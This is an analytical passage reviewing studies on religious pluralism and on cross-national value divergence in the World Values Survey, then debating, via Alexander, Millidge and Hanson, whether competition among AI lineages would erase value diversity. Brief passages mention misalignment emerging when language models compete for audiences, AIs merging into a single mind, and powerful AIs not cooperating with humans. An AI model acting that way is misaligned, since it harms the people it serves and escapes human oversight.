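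Chaves and Gorski (2001), in *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation*, found 26 publications with 193 statistical tests of whether religious variety is related to participation. More variety went with significantly less participation in 86 tests and significantly more in 60, while 47 showed no clear relationship. Finke and Stark's first study, of American cities in 1906, showed a positive relationship only after they controlled for the percentage of Catholics. Without that control, the correlation was −0.40.

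Daniel Olson showed in 1999 that controlling for the number of Catholics could itself produce the positive relationship between diversity and church membership, because that number is used to calculate both. He invented a meaningless denomination by adding together moderate Protestants, Jews and Mormons, and controlling for its size also turned the relationship positive.

Voas, Olson and Crockett (2002), in *Religious pluralism and participation*, extended the criticism to nearly the whole literature. Even if variety has no effect on anybody, the two measures will usually be correlated, because researchers calculate both from the sizes of the same groups. Consider four imaginary towns in which Catholic numbers differ for reasons unrelated to competition:

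| Town | Baptists | Catholics | Church members | Chance that two members differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% | 42% | 9% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 60% | 44% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| D | 10% | 50% | 60% | 28% |

The only difference between A and B, and between C and D, is the number of Catholics. Yet a researcher would conclude from the first pair that variety increases membership, and from the second that it reduces membership. Whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on whether the group that varies most is small or large. Voas and colleagues concluded that almost all the earlier findings, on both sides, should be abandoned, and that there was no compelling evidence that variety affects membership.

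Later researchers tried to avoid this problem. Montgomery, in *A Formalization and Test of the Religious Economies Model*, calls one place more competitive than another if it has all of the other's denominations and more, a definition that ignores their sizes. *Religious Pluralism and Religious Adherence in U.S. Counties* followed counties from 1980 to 1990 and found a positive relationship between pluralism and adherence. Following the same counties removes the effect of permanent differences between them, but the two measures are still linked arithmetically, because a small church that grows will raise both.

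*Sacred Canopies or Religious Markets* (Olson, Voas et al., 2020) tests instead whether variety at one date predicts later changes in participation. Using data on all American counties from 1980 to 2010, it finds that participation later fell more in more diverse counties, and that the effect is large on several measures of diversity. This is the best evidence so far, and it supports Berger, although diverse counties may differ in other ways that also draw people away from church. If the paper is right, religious variety partly undermines itself by making people more likely to end up without a religion.

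Even so, small religions may survive. Chaves and Gorski cite several studies in which members of a religious group were more committed where the group was a smaller share of the population, though not every study found this. They set this aside as a separate question, since a group with 10% of the population might face one large rival or nine small ones. It is arguably the more important question for the survival of variety, because a minority that keeps its own members can last even while total attendance falls.

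## Differences in values between countries

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, provides more direct evidence of what people value than languages, company laws or church membership do. Every few years, researchers in each participating country interview a new representative sample of adults about topics such as whether divorce is ever justifiable, which qualities children should learn, and how much confidence they have in churches. By 2022, they had completed seven rounds, or waves.

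Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used this survey to test whether countries are becoming more alike, and found that their values had diverged. From more than a thousand questions, they selected the 40 about values that every wave had included. They kept the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice, which left 406,185 respondents.

### Where countries moved apart

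Jackson and Medvedev put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers within each country, and calculated two measures. A question's value variation is the standard deviation of the country averages in a given wave. If three countries average 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the variation is 0.1, and if they later average 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it has doubled. A country's value distinctiveness is the distance between its average and the median country's, averaged over all 40 questions. Albania, for example, scored 0.57 on the importance of teaching children hard work when the median was 0.55, a distance of 0.02 on that question.

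Both measures rose. Variation increased on 27 of the 40 questions and by 28% overall (Talhelm, 2026, *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*). The increase was much larger on some questions, including 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. These questions all concern what the political scientist Christian Welzel calls emancipative values, which put the freedom of the individual above the demands of the group. Countries tended to diverge more on questions that were more closely related to those values (a correlation of 0.54). For the contrast between religious and secular values, the correlation was only 0.19, which could easily be due to chance.

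Australia and Pakistan show how values diverged. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest figures, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. Australians also became much more accepting of divorce (from 0.45 to 0.74), while Pakistanis hardly changed (from 0.10 to 0.15). The pattern for divorce is the more common one. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, averages moved towards emancipative values in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

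The overall change is small in absolute terms. On a scale of 0 to 1, the standard deviation rose by about 0.004 per wave, or 0.024 over the whole period. Most of the rise came in the first five waves, after which it levelled off. A single dimension, closely tied to emancipative values, accounts for 65% of the variation between countries, and countries have mainly moved further apart on this dimension, where they already differed. In Stirling's terms this adds disparity, but it doesn't show that any new kind of value system has appeared.

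### Did the countries change, or the list of countries?

The survey has added countries over the years, and unusual newcomers would have increased variation even if nobody's values had changed. Jackson and Medvedev therefore separated each country's typical distinctiveness from its change over time, and found that changes within countries accounted for the trend. They also repeated the analysis with the 54 countries that had taken part in at least three waves, the 32 in at least four, and the 18 in at least five. Distinctiveness rose at about the same rate in every group. Correcting for the resemblance between nearby countries (Galton's problem) did not change the result.

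The strictest check uses 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. They were more distinctive in both later decades than in the 1990s, but the estimated change from the 2000s to the 2010s was slightly negative and not significant.

New entrants therefore can't explain the divergence. The earliest figures are still uncertain, because very few countries took part in the 1980s. Jackson and Medvedev's pairwise comparison included only 11 countries in the first wave, compared with 52 in the seventh. Figures that use the first wave as their baseline, including the 141%, are less certain than the finding that variation rose.

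Across pairs of countries, the association between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.13 in the third wave, which had 48 countries, to 0.35 in the seventh. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that neighbours have converged while the world as a whole has diverged. The statistic shows only that neighbours became more alike relative to distant countries, which could also happen if regions moved apart while neighbours stayed as different as before. Talhelm cites more direct evidence from Europe, where values converged among European Union members between 1992 and 2011 and diverged between members and non-members.

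Countries can also diverge in their values while people within each country come to agree more. *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures*, by Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel, compares 85 African ethnic and language groups and concludes that development and modernization make the cultures within a country more alike. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries, but countries whose citizens agreed more with one another tended to differ more from the rest of the world. Sweden and Norway have moved towards consensus on divorce and abortion, while China and Ghana have moved towards consensus on different values.

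### Studies that find convergence

Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, compared values in 18 countries, chosen to represent the world's cultural range, in 1995–98 and 2010–14. The countries converged on the qualities parents want in their children, which shifted from religion and obedience towards independence and responsibility. They diverged on moral questions such as homosexuality, abortion and divorce, even though acceptance grew overall. The distance between countries stayed the same on the importance of religion, work, family, friends and leisure. Kaasa and Minkov saw no evidence to support a forecast of full convergence.

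Economists have more often found that countries grow alike, and have studied trade and migration as possible causes. *Product-Based Cultural Change* (Thoenig, Maystre and colleagues, 2009) used 12 questions about parents and children, asked in 79 countries between 1989 and 2004. It measured the distance between two countries as the chance that two people, one picked at random from each, would answer a question differently. On average, a Dane and a Swede disagreed on 34% of the questions, and a Dane and a Tanzanian on 56%. Among pairs of countries with data throughout the period, the average distance fell by 0.7 percentage points, and the paper attributed 67% of this trend to trade.

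*Product-based cultural change* (Maystre, Olivier and colleagues, 2013), the published version of this work, uses 30 questions and only 31 countries, and finds a fall of half a point. It explains the effect of trade by extending Bisin and Verdier's model, in which parents put effort into passing on their own cultural type. Companies design and advertise each product for a particular type of person. When two countries open their markets to each other, designing for types that exist in both becomes more profitable. People of those types then have more products they like, so belonging to the type becomes more rewarding and parents have more reason to pass it on. As the type grows, companies make still more products for it. This positive frequency dependence works against the extra effort that parents in a minority make. A temporary opening to trade can change a country's values permanently.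 The earlier version has some evidence of this, because more trade brought countries closer together but less trade did little to move them apart.

The association was stronger for differentiated goods than for interchangeable ones such as raw materials, as the theory predicts. It was also small. Doubling the trade between two countries is associated with an estimated drop of about 0.17 percentage points in the chance that their citizens disagree.

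Rapoport, Sardoschau and Silve (2020), in *Migration and Cultural Change*, found that countries grew more similar in their values after migration between them increased. With more waves of the survey and stricter controls than Maystre and colleagues had used, they no longer found an effect of trade. They conclude that migrants make countries more similar mainly by sending the host country's values home, as they send money, rather than by bringing their own values to the host country. Their evidence is that the effect of migration was stronger after ten years than immediately, and that it was about the same size when they left out foreign-born respondents, although this check covered so few countries that the result was no longer statistically significant in the strictest version.

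Emigrants' influence on their home countries can also drive people apart. Rapoport and colleagues cite a study of Moldova, where emigration to Western democracies and emigration to Russia pushed voters back home in opposite directions. The size of the overall effect is unclear because two of their figures conflict. They estimate that 10% more migration raises similarity by a fifth of a standard deviation, which implies that slightly more than doubling migration from Mexico would make Mexico as similar to the United States as Canada is. But they also say that this would take an eightfold rise.

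| Study | Countries | Period | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Medvedev | 76 | 1981–2022 | 40 on many subjects | Divergence on 27 questions |
| Kaasa and Minkov | 18 | 1995–98 and 2010–14 | Child-raising, morality, priorities in life | Convergence, divergence and no change, respectively |
| Thoenig and colleagues | 79, of which 52 took part at least twice | 1989–2004 | 12 on parents and children | Chance of disagreement fell by 0.7 points |
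| Maystre and colleagues | 31 | 1989–2004 | 30 with the best coverage | Chance of disagreement fell by 0.5 points |
| Rapoport and colleagues | Varies; 24 in the main fixed sample | 1981–2014 | Child-raising, priorities, trust, gender, freedom of choice | Pairs with growing migration became closer |

### Why one survey gives several answers

All five studies use the World Values Survey, so their disagreement must come from how they used it, and mostly from which questions they chose. Looking only at sexual morality will show divergence, while looking at what people want for their children will probably show convergence. Kaasa and Minkov found both in the same 18 countries.

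The choice of countries also affects whether a study finds convergence. The published trade study covers 31 countries, of which 20 are European, and does not include Pakistan. Its period begins as communism was collapsing in eastern Europe. If neighbouring countries have been growing more alike, a mostly European sample will show convergence even while the world as a whole diverges.

Jackson and Medvedev found that obedience was one of the values on which countries diverged most. Kaasa and Minkov's findings conflict with this, partly because they cover a different period. Their comparison starts in the mid-1990s, so it leaves out the first two survey waves, and it ends after the overall divergence had slowed.

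The measures also differ because the chance that two people disagree depends on how divided each country is, as well as on how far apart the countries are. Suppose that half the people in each of two countries answer yes to a question. Two people from different countries then disagree 50% of the time. If both countries move to 90% yes, the figure drops to 18%, although the countries are still identical. If only one of them moves to 90%, the figure stays at 50%, although the countries now differ by 40 percentage points.

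Subtracting the average disagreement inside the two countries solves this problem because the remainder depends only on how much the countries' answers differ. In Maystre and colleagues' data, people from different countries disagreed 53% of the time on average, and people from the same country 48%. About nine tenths of the "distance" between countries was therefore disagreement within them. (In the earlier version, the share was about three fifths.) Disagreement within countries also fell over the period. The half-point fall in distance between countries is therefore weak evidence that they became more alike, since it may mean that people came to agree more with their own compatriots, which is a loss of within-group diversity. This objection applies less to the trade estimates because they control for disagreement inside each country.

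Rapoport and colleagues' index also can't show whether the whole world converged, because they rescale similarity within each wave so that the average pair of countries always scores zero. The index can show that Mexico and the United States grew closer compared with other pairs, but this could have happened even if countries diverged overall.

How similar two countries' values appear depends on the formula used to compare them. In one comparison of the qualities people want in children, the United States and South Africa were the most similar pair when measured by the distance between national percentages, but Germany and Switzerland were the most similar when measured by the chance that two people give the same answer. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.20.

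Jackson and Medvedev's measures are the most suitable for between-group diversity because they compare national averages directly. Their data also cover the longest period and the most countries with repeated observations. The trade and migration studies do not refute Jackson and Medvedev.

They ask which pairs of countries grow closer, and countries can grow closer to their partners while the world as a whole spreads out.

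### Parallel paths, multiple modernities and seeds

Older theories of modernization predicted that countries' values would converge, because industry, cities and schooling would have the same effect everywhere. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart agreed that economic development pushes societies in a common direction, from traditional and survival-oriented values towards secular and self-expressive ones. But he thought they moved along parallel paths from different starting points, so the gaps between them would remain.

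Much of the evidence is consistent with countries' values changing along parallel paths. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World*, a study of 78 countries found that most were becoming more individualistic, although differences between them remained. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that countries' positions on Inglehart's two dimensions correlate at 0.92 and 0.95 from one wave to the next. Such correlations mean that countries keep their order, but they don't establish whether the gaps are constant, because the correlation would be 1 even if every country's distance from the average doubled. Parallel paths imply constant variation, which Jackson and Medvedev roughly found in the later waves but clearly did not find in the earlier ones.

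The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt proposed that there are "multiple modernities", because societies adopt similar institutions but run them in their own ways. Talhelm gives the example of Japanese universities, which have laboratories, doctoral students and tenure like American ones, but hire their own graduates more often. Pay in Japan also depends more on seniority, so people have less reason to change jobs. Eisenstadt's theory explains why differences might survive modernization, but it doesn't clearly predict that they will grow.

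Talhelm does predict that differences will grow, at least in some cases. He compares modernization to water on a seed. Wealth gives people more choices, they choose according to the values they already have, and small differences become large ones. The historian Fernand Braudel had argued similarly that poverty made medieval civilizations resemble one another. Talhelm suggests that differences can also grow when people move to places where others share their values, when contact with foreigners makes people more attached to their own traditions, or when politicians win support by stressing what divides groups.

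A theory like this needs to predict when differences will grow, or it could explain any result. Talhelm suggests that behaviour which depends directly on money, such as divorce or living alone, will tend to converge, while attitudes and values will tend to diverge.

One of Talhelm's main examples doesn't support his argument, because the two places in it became more alike. Between 2000 and 2021, the share of people who thought it important to teach children responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell from 53% to 47% in Canada, so the gap shrank from 34 points to 5. Talhelm treats these opposite movements as a sign that wealth affects different cultures differently.

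### Rice and wheat in China

Talhelm's own evidence comes from China, where comparing provinces avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. Growing rice in flooded paddies required neighbours to share irrigation and labour, and he argues that this left the rice-growing south more collectivistic than the wheat-growing north. As people left farming, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and its collectivism rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020. If modernization erased such legacies, the difference between provinces should have faded over this period.

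Unequal growth does not obviously explain why the rice provinces remain less individualistic than the wheat provinces. The rice provinces started out slightly richer (708 yuan per person, against 613) and grew slightly faster, so if wealth made people individualistic, they should have caught up.

There are only 31 provinces, though, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about −0.19 to 0.50 for the first correlation and from 0.03 to 0.65 for the second. Talhelm points out that only the second is statistically significant, but this doesn't make the difference between them significant. Testing the difference requires knowing how closely the provinces' collectivism scores in 1982 match those in 2020. *New Collectivism Index Offers Dataset for Exploring Regional Differences and Change*, by the team that built the index, gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.93 between census years, and the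 years furthest apart probably have one of the lowest. At 0.66, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the rise from the first correlation to the second, so chance could easily have produced it. The rise would be significant only if the correlation between the two years' scores were above roughly 0.84. Neighbouring provinces also resemble each other, so there are fewer than 31 independent cases.

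With a correlation of 0.66, a study would need about 60 provinces to establish a rise of this size. The index also covers 356 prefectures, which are smaller than provinces. Comparing prefectures over the same decades would be a better test if the analysis accounted for similarities between neighbouring ones.

Even if the correlation had certainly risen, that would not show that the gap between rice and wheat provinces had widened. A correlation measures how closely the differences among provinces track rice farming, not how large those differences are. If the differences had halved since 1982, a correlation of 0.38 now would mean almost the same rice–wheat gap as a correlation of 0.18 did then, even though the provinces had become much more alike overall. To show divergence, Talhelm would need to report the size of the gap in each census.

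The index is also an awkward test of his theory because it measures the kinds of behaviour he expects to converge, such as divorce, living alone and living in three-generation households. Behaviour and values can also move in different directions. *Chinese culture became more individualistic* uses divorce and household size as signs of rising individualism, but cites research in which people's stated values became less individualistic between 1990 and 2007. *时空跃迁*, a Chinese critique of the rice theory, argues that the south has become more individualistic than the north because it opened to the world first. The Chinese data are good evidence that regional differences aren't disappearing rapidly, but they don't establish that those differences have grown.

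### Lasting variety or a difference in timing

Countries can diverge for decades simply because some of them change first. Imagine that two countries will both go from almost no acceptance of homosexuality to almost complete acceptance, along the same S-shaped curve, but that one starts 30 years after the other:

| Year | First country | Second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 12% | 1% | 11 points |
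| 2000 | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| 2015 | 82% | 18% | 64 points |
| 2030 | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| 2050 | 99% | 88% | 11 points |

A survey that ran from 1980 to 2015 would show rapid divergence that slowed towards the end, much as Jackson and Medvedev found. Religious diversity scores can rise and then fall for the same reason.

Hong Kong's attitudes to homosexuality fit this explanation well. Between 2000 and 2020, acceptance rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half, but Hong Kong in 2020 was close to where Canada had been in 2000. The two had similar incomes throughout, so current wealth can't explain the delay. The economy people grew up in might explain it, if they form their values when they are young. Talhelm recommends testing for such delays.

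Other findings are harder to explain by some countries changing later than others. Pakistanis came to value obedience more, while Australians came to value it less. If Pakistan were only changing later, its values should have stayed the same or moved in the same direction as Australia's. Asia's average also stayed flat on the questions where countries' answers diverged most, even though parts of Asia became rich.

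Jackson and Medvedev also found that richer countries had more distinctive values in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. Wealth could still have changed values in Asia, because distinctiveness measures only how far a country is from the median, not in which direction. If the median country is at 0.3, a country that moves from 0.1 to 0.5 has changed a great deal but is as distinctive as before.

The levelling-off since the mid-2000s fits both explanations. If the divergence was a temporary stage, variation should eventually fall as the late countries catch up and the early ones reach the limits of how far they can change. If the differences are lasting, variation should stay high even after the late countries have been wealthy for a generation or two. Few non-Western countries have been rich for that long, so it is too early to tell from the survey which explanation is right for sexual morality,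 where most of the divergence occurred.

The survey is strong evidence against the idea that contact quickly makes values alike. Trade, travel and communication grew enormously between 1981 and 2022, but the average difference between countries did not shrink. More globalized countries were also no closer to the world's median values than less globalized ones. Jackson and Medvedev caution that this may be peculiar to the decades after decolonization and the Cold War, when many governments had reasons to define their countries against the West. Differences that governments promote for such reasons may not outlast the rivalry with the West.

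## Whether stronger competition erases differing values

National values did not converge between 1981 and 2022, but competition between countries was fairly mild in those decades. AI lineages may compete much harder, since a customer can replace one system with another in an afternoon.

People disagree about whether stronger competition would erase differences in values. The essayist Scott Alexander argues that competition strips away everything except what helps competitors win, so the survivors become alike. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that competition produces variety. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that competition between cultures has become too weak and that their values are drifting as a result.

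### Alexander's island of rats

Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, to stand for any system that pushes its members into doing what none of them wants. In one example, a few rats reach an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until the island can feed no more. One group then gives up art to look for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any group that takes it up again dies out.

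The general argument is roughly this:

1. Competitors sometimes get a chance to give up something they value in return for an advantage.
2. Those who take the chance grow at the expense of those who refuse.
3. Once every survivor has taken it, the advantage disappears, because everyone has it, but the value does not come back.
4. New technology keeps creating such chances.
5. If competition is intense enough, the survivors therefore end up valuing nothing except what helps them compete.

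Alexander names four things that have held this process back. Spare resources give people room to act in ways that don't help survival or growth. Bodies have limits, so a slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Companies have to please customers and workers, and politicians have to please voters. Governments, religions and social codes punish people who gain by harming everyone else.

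He expects technology to weaken all of these. Minds that can copy themselves would soon use up any spare resources, and a company with robots no longer has to attract workers. Even now, competitors can sometimes win without doing what people want. A coffee plantation that must satisfy its customers will still use a pesticide that makes them ill if the pesticide raises the harvest and the customers don't find out. In an October 2025 paper introduced by Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, Batu El and James Zou similarly reported that misalignment emerged when language models competed for audiences.

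Alexander's remedy is a single AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to stop the competition. This remedy would not suit anyone who wants competing AIs as insurance, because variety would then depend on whether that one AI protected it.

*slaying alexanders moloch*, a reply on the weblog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, when even 95% selfishness would leave room for niceness. But if the unselfish 5% puts people at a net disadvantage, competition would remove it too.

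A better objection is that the last step doesn't follow from the others. The earlier steps show that competition removes values that put their holders at a disadvantage, which is close to Dafoe's view of societies, but a value with no such effect could survive. Even those who live only to compete don't all have to do so in the same way; one group of rats might live on nuts and another on shellfish.

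Alexander qualified his argument in a later essay, *Studies On Slack*. He imagines animals that could evolve eyes only by acquiring three parts in order. Each part raises the food an animal needs by 1%, and none is any use without the others. Under relentless competition, an animal with one part always loses to an animal with none, so eyes never appear. With no competition, eyes might appear but wouldn't spread. So the strongest competitors evolve in an environment with some slack.

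Groups that compete with each other can still give their members slack. A university that reviews its researchers every year will get safe, forgettable papers, whereas one that grants tenure may get a discovery that makes it famous. But competition between groups rewards a result regardless of how the members produce it. In an experiment that Alexander describes, scientists killed off insect populations that grew too large, hoping the insects would evolve to have fewer young, but they evolved to eat one another's young instead.

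### Millidge's plankton

Millidge gave his reply to Alexander in a talk in December 2025, which he posted in January 2026. Plankton already live under the kind of competition that Alexander fears, and they have not become a single super-plankton. Millidge reasons as follows:

1. No organism can be best at everything, because energy spent on one ability is not available for another, and further improvement in any ability tends to bring smaller gains. Competitors therefore specialize.
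2. A successful species creates openings for others, including species that specialize in countering it, which produces negative frequency dependence.
3. Harsh competition also produced human beings and their values. Affection helps people cooperate, anger punishes those who cheat, and curiosity leads to useful discoveries.
4. Intense competition among AIs could therefore produce many kinds of AI, some with values that people would recognize.

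He sees little benefit in slack. When selection relaxes, organisms change at random, and most random changes make them worse without adding anything we would value.

Millidge does not expect cooperative values to emerge everywhere. He thinks they depend on these conditions:

| Condition | Why cooperative values depend on it |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member, whereas a dictator needs nobody's agreement |
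| Gains from dealing with others | Agents with completely opposed goals have nothing to offer each other |
| Cheating is possible, but others can detect and punish it | Many values exist to discourage cheating and would have no purpose if nobody could cheat |
| Memory and reputation | Cooperation pays when agents expect to meet again and remember how the other behaved |
| Good communication | Agents need it to reach agreements |
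| Limited computing power | Agents who can't work out exactly when cheating would pay adopt general rules, such as "do not steal" |

The last condition is the least obvious. An agent with enough foresight might keep all its promises because it had calculated that keeping them was to its advantage, without valuing honesty at all.

Millidge also worries that AIs could cooperate so well that they stop being separate. A pharaoh who wanted a larger empire had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. Problems like these have limited the size of empires. An AI could instead send out an exact copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Minds might also merge, much as single cells once combined into animals. If joining the largest mind is always better than staying separate, only one mind will remain, and Millidge sees no way to reverse that.

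He suggests that such a mind might still have fairly good values, because others would join only if it offered something they could accept. Its size would also have limits. The speed of light might restrict a mind spread around a star to one thought every few minutes, and parts sent to other stars could diverge from the rest.

The argument is weakest where it moves from kinds of organism to kinds of value, since plankton, as Millidge says, have no values. Ecologists also disagree about why so many species of plankton coexist. G. E. Hutchinson suggested in 1961 that the water changes before any species can exclude the rest. If so, the variety comes more from interruptions to competition than from competition itself.

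Millidge's account of cooperation even suggests that AI values would converge. He expects societies of AIs to reinvent something like liberal tolerance, just as cooperation evolved separately in many animals. A world of specialized AIs with the same cooperative norms might be pleasant to live in, but its groups would differ little in their values, and there would be no alternative to fall back on if the shared norms were wrong.

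People have also cooperated mostly with others of similar power, and their treatment of other species is a bad precedent for how AIs much more powerful than people would treat them. When critics pressed him on this, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't reliably produce good values and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans.

### Hanson's broken engine

Hanson's theory of cultural drift, which he explains in the podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, rests on a distinction between selection within a culture and selection of whole cultures. One person can try a new phone or recipe, and others copy it if it works. But no one can change alone what marriage means or which careers bring respect, because those norms exist only when people share them. Such norms improve mainly when cultures with good ones grow and cultures with bad ones shrink or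 die, which requires many cultures.

The same is true of species, whose members must share certain features to interbreed. Hanson reports that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats with many small species, such as reefs and rivers, than from large open ones. Industries with many small companies likewise innovate more than concentrated ones. Ivan objected that cultures are not cleanly separated, since a company's finance department may learn more from other finance departments than from its own engineers. Hanson granted that the relevant group depends on the behaviour. He worries most about behaviour that only a whole nation, or the whole world, can change.

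On his account, the conditions for selecting whole cultures have worsened in four ways:

| | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly villages of about a thousand people | One or two hundred nations, whose elites are much alike |
| Fate of a culture with harmful norms | Famine, disease or war soon ends it | It stays rich and safe, and loses ground slowly through low birth rates |
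| Time in which the world economy doubles | About 1,000 years | Under 20 years |
| Attitude to changing norms | People try to keep them as they are | People admire activists and youth movements that change them |

Governments caused much of the loss of cultural variety. In the late nineteenth century, for example, France pressed its peasant regions into a single national culture. Hanson concludes that shared norms now change quickly, for reasons unrelated to whether they help a culture survive, and that corrections come very slowly.

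His main evidence is falling fertility. About half a dozen cultural trends have contributed to it, and he thinks it would be a strange coincidence for so many to lower fertility if cultural evolution were working. He expects the population to shrink and innovation to slow, until insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim, replace the present civilization.

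This evidence has another possible explanation. Contraception, city life and longer schooling reached many countries at about the same time and could have lowered birth rates in each, even if their cultures had remained separate. Hanson's timetable is also a little fast. If the 400,000 Amish keep doubling every 20 years, they will number about 410 million in two centuries and will need nearly three centuries to match today's world population. This assumes that their children stay in the community and that they keep their customs.

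*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if better-adapted groups replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied that people who love things about their culture have reason to care if it disappears, as admirers of Roman culture had reason to regret its replacement by Christianity. This is sensible, but it makes drift a threat to one culture's values rather than a breakdown of evolution. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds the reasoning suspiciously circular, since Hanson partly blames the problem on the wish to protect cherished values from selection.

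The claim that the world has one culture also fits poorly with the World Values Survey. Hanson dismisses differences in food, clothing and holidays as shallow, but the survey found that countries moved apart on sexual morality and obedience. He could still be right about elites, because the survey samples whole populations. When Ivan asked for a measure of global cultural variety, Hanson said the hard part was deciding how much weight to give each kind of difference. Counting villages has the same problem, because neighbouring villages may have been nearly identical.

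Hanson was still developing the theory in autumn 2026, when he warned that civilizations may keep rising and falling unless people find gentler ways to adapt than mass death and fragmentation. Deliberately restoring variety looks hard, because new communities that stay open to the world tend to lose their children to the mainstream, while insular ones look like cults to their neighbours.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson asks whether AIs or emulated human brains would escape drift. He expects selection among them to be far stronger. They could multiply faster than their economy, so wages would fall to subsistence level and bad norms would again be fatal. He is unsure how varied their cultures would be, because cheaper communication would favour a single culture, but groups might diverge by managing the transition to digital minds differently. He sees no reason for their norms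 to be naturally more or less prone to drift than ours. People who feared misaligned AIs might also control them so tightly that the AIs couldn't form their own cultures, which Hanson considers a neglected downside of AI safety efforts.

If he is right about selection and variety turns out to be low, digital minds would face harsh selection among few alternatives. A mistake they all shared could then do great damage before a better norm appeared.

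### A trait that costs 1%

Suppose two large groups start out equal in size, but members of one have a trait, such as a habit of making art, that lowers their growth by 1% a generation. After n generations, that group is 0.99ⁿ times as large as the other. Its share of the total falls from 50% to 27% after 100 generations and to 0.7% after 500. Five hundred generations would take people about 12,500 years, but AI systems with a new generation every three months would take 125 years. If the trait doesn't affect growth, the shares stay at 50% apart from random changes.

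This is Alexander's argument in miniature, and for large populations it is hard to escape. The result is different when there are few competitors. Suppose that every culture in each generation copies the trait of some culture in the previous one, and that cultures without the costly trait are 1% more likely to serve as the model. A standard formula from population genetics then gives the chance that the costly trait ends up everywhere, if half the cultures have it at the start:

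| Number of cultures | A trait that costs 1% | A trait that costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 50% |
| 100 | 27% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 50% |

With ten cultures, luck matters so much that selection barely acts against a harmful trait. This supports Hanson's claim that a world with few cultures can't weed out harmful norms, although real cultures don't copy each other at random. Variety also disappears faster when there are few cultures. For a harmless trait, the chance that two randomly chosen cultures differ halves about every 7 generations with ten cultures, and about every 69,000 with 100,000. A dozen AI lineages that copied each other could lose their differences this way without any pressure against particular values.

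Millidge would ask whether the trait is still a 1% disadvantage once we count how others respond to it. Suppose the trait is honesty, and that honest agents gain up to 3% from dealing with one another, in proportion to how many others are honest. They then do better than dishonest agents if more than a third of the population is honest, and worse if less than a third is. As with languages, the outcome depends on the starting share. Reputation helps honest agents find each other, and those who can will prosper even in small numbers. A good value like honesty may well survive this kind of competition, but dishonesty then disappears, which leaves less variety.

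Some traits are a slight disadvantage in ordinary times but occasionally vital. In another of Alexander's examples, a rare solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield, and having a shield raises the food an animal needs by 1%. Unshielded animals crowd out shielded ones between flares, so the next flare kills nearly all the animals. If the shield lowers growth by 1% and a flare comes every 1,000 generations, a population that starts out half shielded will have about one shielded animal in 23,000 when the flare arrives. Preserving unpopular value systems as insurance against moral error is a similar trait.

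### Keeping values out of the competition

Many AI alignment researchers assume that sufficiently capable agents could escape this problem. An agent that loves art can compete as hard as its rivals, gather resources and make art later, so its love of art doesn't put it at a disadvantage in the meantime. If every agent can do this, competition no longer affects which values survive, and the initial mixture lasts indefinitely. This would be very good for variety if the first AIs had varied values, but if they didn't, the loss of variety would be permanent.

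The plan works only if the agent's successors still love art. An exact copy presumably would, but a competitive agent also needs better designs, and any redesign might change its values. Checking for this takes time and rules out some promising changes. A rival that accepts any powerful successor can skip the checks. If the checks slow growth by 1% a generation, preserving one's own values is itself a competitive disadvantage, and the earlier figures apply to it.

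Human history gives this objection some support. Britain's American colonies broke away, yet they spread its language and much of its law further than a more cautious parent country might have. The most powerful societies today are not the ones that control their members' beliefs most strictly. But an agent that takes no care over its successors' values will have few descendants that share them. Competition may therefore favour a moderate degree of loyalty, with values that change slowly and keep traces of their origins. Similarly, living things still carry many features of ancestors from hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since.

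As long as rivals remain, an agent that starts spending its resources on art falls behind those that keep investing. An agent that plans to pursue its values later can therefore safely stop competing only if it has won or if everyone has made an enforceable agreement. Separating values from competition may thus depend on the sort of coordination Alexander considered the best restraint on Moloch.

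### How much does natural selection explain?

All these arguments borrow from biology. In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, Bagg (2017) accepts for the sake of argument that every important social practice is an adaptation, but he doubts that knowing this helps us explain any of these practices.

A biologist studying an animal's behaviour can usually concentrate on a few pressures, such as finding food, avoiding predators and attracting mates. But cultural practices can spread through births, conquest, migration, prestige, conformity or simple appeal, and these often conflict. Bagg's examples include Ghanaians who move to the United States, young French Muslims who joined the Islamic State, and gay people who leave conservative towns for New York. Each destination gains members, but perhaps for opposite reasons. Researchers can't randomly assign religions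 to societies to learn which reasons matter. Historians already knew the answer in cases where the evidence is good, such as the spread of better weapons.

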